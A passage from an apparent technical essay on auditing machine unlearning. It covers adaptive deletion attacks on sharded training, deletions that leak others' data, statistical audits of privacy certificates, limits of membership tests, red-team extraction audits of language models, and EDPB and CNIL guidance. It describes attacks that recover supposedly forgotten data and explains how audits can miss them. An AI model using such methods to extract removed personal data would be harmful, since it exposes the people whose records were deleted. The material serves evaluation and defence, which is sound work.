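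An adversary who sees only the votes requests the deletion of every example that the system gets right. Each remaining example has both copies in one shard, so the system gets it wrong. Full retraining would reshuffle the data and again get about two-thirds right. Being wrong on every remaining example is therefore certain after SISA's unlearning but practically impossible after retraining. SISA's guarantee holds perfectly when requests are fixed in advance, but these requests depend on the model's answers. Gupta, Jung and colleagues prove that no ε, however large, makes the guarantee hold for them if δ is below 1/4.

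They also tested the idea on real image classifiers, this time with each shard's model public. Networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so an adversary can guess which shard holds an example. The adversary deleted examples that seemed to come from half of the shards, which made those shards' models less accurate than the others. Full retraining wouldn't produce this pattern.

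Their remedy is differential privacy, the same tool that protects a reusable holdout from an analyst who keeps asking questions. The provider adds randomness to the published answers so that they reveal little about how SISA split the data, and a guarantee for fixed requests then extends to adaptive ones. But the privacy budget runs out. If each prediction uses ε′ and the total budget is ε, the provider must retrain everything after

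ε² / (8 ε′² ln(1/δ))

predictions. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 10^-5, that is 27 predictions. The team acknowledges that the constants in its theorems won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In the experiments, though, much less noise than the theory requires was enough to stop this particular attack.

Deterministic methods do not have this weakness, and neither do methods that draw all their randomness after the request arrives, including several that add fresh noise to a convex model.

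Even a guarantee against adaptive requests may not protect the deleted data, because the requests themselves can carry information about it. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) constructs an algorithm that satisfies a stricter version of the 2021 definition and still exposes deleted records. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public bulletin board. Someone requests the deletion of Alice's message, and then of Bob's if Alice's message mentions Bob, or Charlie's if it doesn't. Anyone who later sees whose message is missing learns something about what Alice wrote.

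Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who never asked for deletion. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a provider publishes the median, 40. The person who earns 60 then asks for deletion, and the provider recomputes the median from scratch. Four salaries remain, so the usual convention of taking the lower middle value gives 30. The provider has retrained perfectly, but the deletion has exposed the salary of someone who didn't request it.

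An exact median reveals somebody's salary even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that a provider can perform once with strong privacy for everyone. The attacker controls some special entries in the dataset, and the number remaining determines which questions about the other data the output must answer. As the attacker deletes these entries one by one, the provider answers new questions, until the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of special entries needed grows more slowly than the dataset. The task is artificial. The order of deletions is fixed in advance, so the attack doesn't require adaptivity.

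The (ε, δ) inequality doesn't rule this out because it compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, and the attacker here sees a series of releases. In a simpler example from the same paper, the provider first publishes a random string of bits. When Alice deletes her record, the provider publishes the same string with each bit flipped where her record has a 1. The second string is completely random on its own, so it reveals nothing about Alice, but someone who kept the first string can compare the two and read her record exactly. The guarantee therefore covers every attacker who has only the latest release, but not those who kept earlier ones.

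Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement, that an attacker should be able to simulate all the later releases from the first one and the deleted values. Publishing an exact sum meets this requirement, because anyone who knows the old sum and the deleted number can do the subtraction, but publishing an exact median does not. Cohen and colleagues also give versions of the definition for attackers who choose their deletions adaptively, but they deliberately leave the deleted records unprotected.

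### How a test can refute a certificate

An auditor can check a certificate by looking for a test that breaks its limit. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If a test detects the forget set in 20% of unlearned models and wrongly detects it in 1% of retrained ones, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. This one test is enough to disprove a provider's claim that ε = 0.5, because the certificate was supposed to hold for every test. But if both rates are 1%, the auditor learns only that ε is at least zero, which is true by definition, and a better test might still exist.

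Sampling causes less trouble here than in an audit that reports an upper bound on recovery. The auditor repeats the training and unlearning, so the samples are independent draws from the distribution in the claim. The strongest attacker does at least as well as any test the auditor runs, so a lower bound from any test also holds for that attacker.

*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) applies the formula without δ to individual records. Gu, He and Chen report that a leading membership test typically requires training 512 extra models and takes about 4.8 GPU-hours per record. Their version requires training only two models, which are tested on altered copies of the image, and takes 88% less time. With it, they showed that unlearning can leave deleted records exposed and put some retained records at greater risk.

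### The July 2026 audits

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited whole forget sets instead of single records. Their auditor knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the model's initial weights and the order in which training uses the data. The auditor can also rerun the whole procedure on chosen data, but sees only the unlearned model from each test run and doesn't know what noise the provider added.

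For each run, the researchers divide a pool of candidate data into batches and pick half at random. They train a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then unlearn that half. The auditor has to guess which batches the model trained on, and may skip those the auditor is least sure about. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be right half the time. A formula converts the average score over several runs into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

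To make the guesses, the auditor runs the procedure 50 times for calibration and records the resulting models' confidence on each example. The auditor then compares the tested model's confidence with the typical levels for unlearned examples and for examples that were never in the training data.

The tests used CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 classes, and Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100, there was a pool of 4,500 images to forget. The researchers chose these at random in one version and from mostly different classes than the retained images in the other. For Shakespeare's plays, a small text model had to forget 33 of 300 speaking roles. The table shows the lower bounds on ε for methods without a valid certificate.

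| Unlearning method | Images, random choice | Images, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based (a Newton step plus noise) | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | about 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.4 |

On the images, the bounds for these methods were often above 50 or 60, as the paper's summary says, but on Shakespeare they were all below 17. The researchers tested the certified methods only on images, where the bounds were about zero for model clipping and small for rewind-to-delete.

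An ε of 80 is very large, but it describes a whole forget set. By the paper's formula, it corresponds to getting about 66% of 3,000 guesses right, compared with 50% by chance. That is overwhelming evidence that the unlearned models retain traces of the data, but an attacker guessing about one particular image would still often be wrong.

The Hessian-based result is the most useful. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say the method's proof requires a convex loss, which this network doesn't have, and the method got the worst score. Adding more noise lowered the bound but ruined the model.

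| Standard deviation of the noise | Lower bound on ε | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

The audits assume δ = 0, but certificates based on Gaussian noise have a positive δ, so these results do not directly refute them. The researchers' extension to positive δ is useless with thousands of batches, but the basic inequality can still refute moderate claims. A bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses. On a model that never saw any of the candidates, the auditor would reach that score with probability below 10^-100. A certificate with ε = 5 and δ = 10^-5 would therefore allow that score in at most about one run in 100,000. The auditor averaged 71% over ten runs, so at least one run reached that score, and such a certificate would be untenable.

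The near-zero bounds for the certified methods are much weaker evidence. In those audits, the researchers used only six large batches, and there are just 20 ways to choose three of them. An auditor who picked the right three in all 100 runs would have reported a bound of about 3.2, so these audits could not have produced a figure like 80. For gradient ascent, the largest bound was 90 with 4,500 batches of one image but only 1.3 with nine batches of 500. Part of the contrast between certified and heuristic methods therefore comes from how the images were divided into batches.

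The researchers used large batches because the noise in certified methods hides the effect of small ones. They checked this with a simpler form of the auditor on a version of model clipping that had too little noise for a certificate. Batches of 750 gave a bound of 0.11 and batches of 100 gave 0.007, so smaller batches would probably not have helped. The contrast is probably partly real, but the audits can't measure its size.

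Model clipping also scored about zero when its target was ε = 100,000. A guarantee with that ε promises nothing, so either the method works far better than its proof shows or the auditor missed something. Gupta, Jung and colleagues had warned in 2021 that providers might advertise guarantees whose parameters are too large to mean much. The rewind-to-delete model, with its 4% accuracy, had learned so little that there was hardly anything to forget. (Koloskova and Koyejo are also among the inventors of model clipping, so a test by an independent team would be more convincing.)

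To find out how much their auditor misses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested it on convex problems, where they could work out the leakage more precisely. On a one-parameter problem chosen to maximize leakage, the better of two auditors gave a lower bound of 1.45 for a certificate of ε = 5. On logistic regression, a more ordinary task, the bound was zero. Because an auditor can find little or nothing even in simple models, Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe the small bounds as failing to falsify the certificates. Gradient ascent's bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare calls for the same caution, because no proof limits how much that method leaks.

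### When a membership test finds nothing

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that failed membership tests are misleading for another reason. An ordinary test is trained to separate examples that a model trained on from examples it never saw. An unlearned example may belong to neither group, because the model first learned it and then unlearned it. A "never seen" result may only mean that the example is unlike those used to train the test.

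They claim to prove that the resulting bias is unavoidable. Their proof gives an upper limit on the test's error, with an extra term that grows as unlearned examples become less like the test's training examples. A larger upper limit allows more error but doesn't show that the error occurs, so the proof doesn't show that the bias is unavoidable. The practical concern is still reasonable, and the July audits avoid it by calibrating on examples that had actually been unlearned.

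Sun and colleagues propose treating the unlearned examples as a mixture of two groups, those that look like training data and those that look unseen, and estimating the share that look unseen. This doesn't require training extra models, but it fits awkwardly with their argument that unlearned examples are a distinct kind. The estimate also depends on a few summary statistics of the model's internal features. If a provider's unlearning makes those statistics look right but leaves the information elsewhere in the model, the estimated share can be close to 100% while a different attack still recovers the data.

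## What a sampled audit can support, and how far it can be extended

Providers of large language models can't yet rely on certified unlearning. Scholten and colleagues call certified methods impracticable for such models because they change how training works, so they can't be applied to a model that has already learned the data. Model clipping avoids this problem but requires very large amounts of noise. A provider who wants to quantify leakage therefore has to estimate it from samples.

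### Where an average is the right quantity

Sampling has an advantage over proof because its bound needs no assumptions about the model. The auditor only needs to be able to draw from D, run the model and judge the result. 300 attempts give the same 1% bound whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion.

The method also extends to partial leaks. Scholten and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the secret it reveals, and bound the probability that the next answer reveals more than a share x:

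Pr(leak > x) ≤ (share of sampled answers that leaked more than x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

With 300 answers and α = 5%, the second term is 7.1%. If no sampled answer revealed more than a fifth of a forgotten address, the probability that the next one does is at most 7.1%. The bound is much looser than 1%, partly because it holds for every x at once.

An average is best suited to measuring accidental leakage. Suppose a company has removed former customers' details from a support chatbot and worries that an ordinary question will reveal them. The auditor can draw past questions at random from the chatbot's log and run them on the unlearned model. D is then the distribution of users' questions, so the bound applies to those users as long as they keep asking the same sorts of question. But a 1% bound may still be too high. If users ask 100,000 questions a day, it allows 1,000 leaks a day, and lowering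 the limit to one a day would take about 300,000 attempts without a leak.

Averages also work well for comparing two unlearning methods. The auditor runs the same 300 attacks on both models and counts those that succeed on only one. Suppose 15 attacks succeed only on model A and four only on model B. If the two models had the same recovery rate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so B is probably better under D. It might still be worse under another D, just as the rankings in Che and colleagues' comparison differed between prompts and tampering.

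*Open-MMUnlearning* compares ten unlearning methods for models that handle images and text, using one protocol. The researchers chose a version of each model before running the robustness tests, so those tests did not influence the choice. They based the choice on forgetting and general ability, using the same data as the published scores for those two qualities, so those scores are probably slightly too high. Higher scores are better on every measure.

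| Model | Forget quality | General ability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unlearned | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 |
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 |

Gradient ascent has the best robustness score of the ten, but the model is so badly damaged that it may not be answering anything. The first two rows are more worrying, because a model that has unlearned nothing and a model that never saw the forget set differ by less than 0.01 in forget quality. Four of the ten unlearned models also score lower on robustness than the one that has unlearned nothing. Using the same test for every method makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures unlearning.

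The same researchers tested how often each of 13 individual measures correctly ranked a model that had learned the facts against one that hadn't. The best measure, a statistical comparison with a retrained model, was correct 99% of the time. Multiple-choice accuracy was correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who wants to compare methods should do this check first.

A fixed D is also useful for catching regressions, meaning updates that bring forgotten knowledge back. If an update raises p from zero to 2%, 300 fresh draws will include at least one recovery with probability 99.8%. If it raises p to only 0.5%, that probability is 78%. D doesn't need to resemble any attacker for this, because the auditor is only trying to detect a change.

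### The worst-case critic's reply

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that progress against average attacks shouldn't be mistaken for security. They think the field may have made some progress on average-case weaknesses but has barely improved the worst case, and that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

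Some researchers think unlearning has become harder. It originally meant removing one data point, which a tester could check against a retrained model. Developers now want to remove whole topics, such as dangerous biology, and they want the removal to withstand attacks by people who have the weights. For these goals, a model's failure to produce a fact is poor evidence that the fact is gone, and a serious test needs an attack tuned to the particular defence.

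Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that layers of defence which make failures less likely may be good enough because robust guarantees are so hard to achieve. They accept that such layers protect users, but object that complicated and secret defences are hard to test, so nobody can tell how much protection they give.

Neither side needs to dispute the mathematics. They differ about the deployment: whether it has adversaries at all, and what those adversaries can see and change. (Where a usable certificate exists there is less to argue about. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) proves that certified removal limits even adversaries with unlimited computing time.)

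The EDPB makes a similar distinction. Its 2024 opinion on AI models accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model, open to an unknown number of people using an unknown range of methods, and an internal model that only employees can use. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) also cite a court case about a press release. Press releases go to journalists, some of whom are investigators with better research skills than the average reader, so the court asked whether those investigators could identify the person described.

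A public chatbot has both kinds of user, and prompts can spread from one to the other. If one person finds a prompt that extracts the unlearned information and posts it, thousands of others can paste it in without searching for one themselves. Once they do, the log of past questions no longer represents what users ask, so the bound for accidental leakage no longer covers ordinary users either.

### The 300-attempt audit as an accurate certificate

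An auditor can avoid most of this dispute by stating what the audit covered. Suppose the 300 attempts came from ten prompt families, with 30 independent draws from each, and none recovered anything. An accurate certificate might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | No recoveries in 300 attempts. Upper bound on the average recovery rate: 1.0%, at 95% confidence |
| Model | One named version, with its filters and system prompt |
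| Recovery | A reply that states the forgotten fact, in the opinion of a human reader |
| Attack distribution | Ten prompt families with equal weight, from a published generator |
| Unit of sampling | One prompt and one reply, at temperature 1, with no tokens filtered out |
| Dependence | Independent draws within each family. The ten families are fixed, and the bound says nothing about others |
| Access | Text replies only, without probabilities, weights or retraining |
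| Tuning | One model submitted and frozen before the draw. Its developer knew the ten families but had seen none of the 300 prompts |
| Attackers not covered | Anyone who chooses prompts by reading earlier replies, uses another family, repeats one chosen prompt, or retrains the model |

The entries affect what the bound means. On the assumptions used earlier, the same 300 failed attacks would give a bound of about 14% if the ten families were a sample from a larger population, or 2% if the developer had submitted 20 candidates. A reader who sees only "1%, 95% confidence" can't tell which of these audits took place.

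Two of the entries address problems raised by Rando and colleagues. Many evaluations use a second language model as the judge. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can score almost perfectly without being effective, because the judge and the filter miss the same replies. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so a certificate that doesn't name a version may describe a model that no longer exists.

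If the forgotten facts concern different people, the certificate should also report the number of attempts per person or state that it supports no claim about any individual.

### Declaring a limit on the density ratio

The last line of the certificate excludes many attackers. The auditor can extend the certificate to cover some of them by declaring a density-ratio limit M, since an attacker within that limit succeeds on one attempt with probability at most M times p.

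The auditor can choose D so that M is known. Suppose the auditor describes ten kinds of attacker, writes a prompt generator for each, and makes D an equal mixture of the ten. Then M is 10, because an attacker who uses one of these generators, or switches between them, can be at most ten times as likely as the auditor to use a given prompt. After 300 clean attempts, any such attacker has at most a 10% chance of success per attempt.

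The limit also covers attackers who use feedback if, after every reply, they are never more than M times as likely to choose any given prompt next as D is. Each attempt then succeeds with probability at most M·p, whatever they have learned. But with M = 10 and p = 1%, the bound on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds reaches 100% after ten attempts. A successful search also tends to break the condition, because it ends up concentrating on a few promising prompts.

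Nobody can make attackers respect the limit, but the provider can sometimes detect that they don't. If translated prompts have 10% of the weight in D but make up 60% of the extraction attempts in the provider's log, then the ratio is at least 6 for some translated prompt, and a declared limit of 5 is false. The provider can't use the log to confirm a limit, because a family of prompts can have a low ratio overall while a single prompt in it has a very high one.

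### Leaving out whole families

A density-ratio limit doesn't cover prompts that have zero probability under D. To learn something about those prompts, the auditor can test whether resistance to some families transfers to another. The developer unlearns the knowledge using nine of the ten families, and the auditor attacks the result with the tenth. They do this ten times, leaving out a different family each time.

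Testing with held-out attack families can catch a failure that new prompts from familiar families would miss. TAR's developers found one when they left a two-stage retraining attack out of training. Peleg and colleagues also held back new kinds of query, but these recovered almost nothing.

Suppose all ten transfers succeed, with 300 failed attempts on each held-out family. The auditor now has 3,000 failed attempts but only ten families. Treating each family as one independent trial, the upper bound on the share of families that would break the model is

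1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

More prompts per family don't lower this figure. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 families, and 1% takes 299.

Even 26% is optimistic. The ten trials aren't independent, because any two of the ten models share eight training families, and a lucky feature of the training recipe could let all of them pass. The provider will presumably release an eleventh model, trained on all ten families, which hasn't been tested on an unfamiliar one. The test doesn't establish that this model will do at least as well as the others, though that seems reasonable to expect.

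The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the ten families are a random draw from some larger collection, and it supports a claim only about families like those ten. New kinds of attack aren't random draws, because people look for them when the old ones stop working and publish the ones that succeed. An eleventh family invented to break this model is even further from a random draw, so the calculation doesn't cover it.

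### Giving the tester more access

An auditor who can't list future prompts can instead give the tester more power than the expected attacker has. A tester with the weights can do anything a chat user can do, and can also retrain the model. If the best attack available to the tester fails, then every attack available to a chat user will fail too.

Testers don't know their best attack. A prompt they never thought of may do better than the few attacks they run. On five of Che and colleagues' 65 models, for example, a secret prompt attack did better than retraining. Extra access can even make a weak test more likely. Rando and colleagues point out that a search over a model's parameters often has a thousand times as many dimensions as a search over its inputs, and more settings to choose, so testers have more ways to get the search wrong.

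Sarmasarkar and colleagues could give their auditor extra information without this worry because they wanted a lower bound on leakage, and the certified methods they tested are supposed to withstand that stronger auditor anyway. In an audit that reports an upper bound, the extra access makes a failed attack stronger evidence for the bound, but does not prove it.

A successful attack can be hard to interpret too. Most of the unlearned models in Che and colleagues' table failed under retraining, but a provider can't infer from this which of them would be safe behind a chat window. The EDPB describes a similar trade-off in its draft guidelines. Its "contextual" approach considers what each relevant party could do, while its "simplified" approach ignores the differences between parties. The simplified approach is easier and gives more confidence, but it may treat data as personal when the law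 wouldn't. Providers still can't ignore the stronger attacker altogether, because the EDPB wants evaluations of a model's anonymity to consider both direct access to the model and people who were never meant to have access.

### An independent team with a budget

The extensions so far don't require anyone to try hard to break this particular model. The provider can add this by hiring an outside team, letting it adapt its attacks to what it sees, and hiding those attacks from the developer. The developer then can't patch the model against them before the test, and the team has less reason than the developer to stop early.

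*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. If an easy attack extracts personal data, the provider may stop there and assume that all the types of data in the training set are equally exposed, or continue testing to find out which types are harder to extract. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model first on public text and then on medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public text, and the hospital has to decide whether to find out how well the reports are protected.

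If the team finds nothing, the budget is part of the result. "No recovery in 200 hours, with the weights and 50,000 queries" is a claim that a reader can weigh, and "our red team found nothing" isn't. It is still a weaker claim than it sounds. Suppose that the team's chance of success per hour is constant. After 200 hours without success, the 95% upper bound on that chance is

ln 20 / 200 ≈ 1.5% per hour.

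At that rate the team would have a 14% chance of success in another ten hours and a 95% chance in another 200, so the result is compatible with a model that would very probably fail if the team had twice as long. A team that learns as it goes may also have a better chance in its second 200 hours than in its first.

Hiring more teams helps in the same limited way as adding families. If ten independent teams fail, the upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed within the same budget is again 26%, and it applies only to teams like those the provider chose to hire.

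Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. The team could give its attacks to a regulator, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them before the test and reveal the attacks later. Once the developer has seen the attacks and changed the model, the next audit needs new ones.

### What regulators have said about the limits of testing

The European Data Protection Board's opinion tells national regulators to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a provider's tests, and warns that success against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, applies the same caution within each type of attack, so that resistance to one membership test, for instance, doesn't imply resistance to another. It adds that a quick attempt to make a model repeat its training data can show that the model has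 memorised something, but can't rule out memorisation.

Both bodies want the details in writing. The documents that the EDPB would ideally like regulators to check include reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results and "metrics on the likelihood of re-identification". The CNIL asks for scenarios that run from the weakest attackers to the strongest. The certificate above would supply much of this, and its upper bound could serve as one of the metrics.

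That falls short of accepting the bound as sufficient. The EDPB's opinion and the CNIL's guidance both require the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant, but neither gives a threshold rate. The EDPB also notes that no item on its list is conclusive. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the provider's measures were effective, it may find that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, so the provider must explain why untested attacks don't matter.

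These documents are about anonymity, which is different from removal. A model could have one person's data completely removed and still hold the data of a million others. The EDPB's 2026 draft is open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft expressly gives no guidance on laws that require the erasure of original data.

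Shrishak's *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025), a report that the EDPB commissioned, does discuss erasure, though it gives its author's views and not the board's. Shrishak considers retraining without the data effective but expensive, and finds that approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. He is particularly critical of using membership tests as evidence. Testers treat a success rate of about 50% as a sign of deletion, but a well-built model may resist such tests even for data it was trained on, and then the 50% rate is not evidence of deletion. The same objection applies to any audit whose attacks would also have failed before unlearning, which is a good reason to run the 300 attempts on the original model too.

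Some parts of unlearning audits may become more standardised. *Position* (2025) lists ways unlearning might help companies comply with the EU's AI Act and identifies technical gaps in each. In the *PANAME* project, CNIL, the French data protection authority, and three French partners, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, are building a software library over 18 months to unify how testers measure the privacy of models. A shared library would make audits easier to compare, but it would also give every developer the same list of attacks to prepare for.

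The CNIL expects providers to repeat their analysis as attacks improve, and it may order a provider to retrain or withdraw a model after a serious incident. A provider may escape liability for a later extraction if its original analysis was sufficient and well documented, and if an unforeseeable change in the state of the art made the extraction possible. An attack already published when the auditor chose D would presumably not count as such a change.
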